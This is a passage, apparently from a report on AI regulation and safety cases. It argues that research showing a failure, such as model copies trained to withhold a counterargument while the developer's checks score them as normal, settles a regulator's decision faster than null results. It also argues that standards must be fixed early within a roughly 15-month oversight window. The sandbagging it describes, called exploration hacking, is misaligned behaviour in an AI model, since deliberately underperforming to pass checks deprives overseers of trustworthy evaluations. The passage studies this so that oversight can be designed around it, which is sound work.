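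A regulator is most likely to reject a case because of a failure that the developer's own tests missed. Suppose independent researchers trained two copies of a similar model to withhold the same counterargument, and the developer's checks gave the copies a normal score. The regulator would then know that a normal score can't rule out exploration hacking, and should refuse any case that relies on the score to do so. If capable testers tried to get such a model past the checks and failed, that would be weaker evidence for the case, since the next group might succeed. Research can therefore settle the decision much faster when it finds a failure than when it doesn't.

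Research results also have to come early. If a regulator takes twelve months to write and consult on a standard, and a developer then takes six to gather the evidence, the research has to be finished eighteen months before the model is ready. The oversight window in the accelerating example is only about 15 months, so a regulator who waited until near-human systems existed to learn which tests mattered would publish the standard too late. The regulator could save most of that time by fixing the form of the evidence in advance, such as the number of test questions and who may set them, and leaving only the permitted error rate to be decided for each model.
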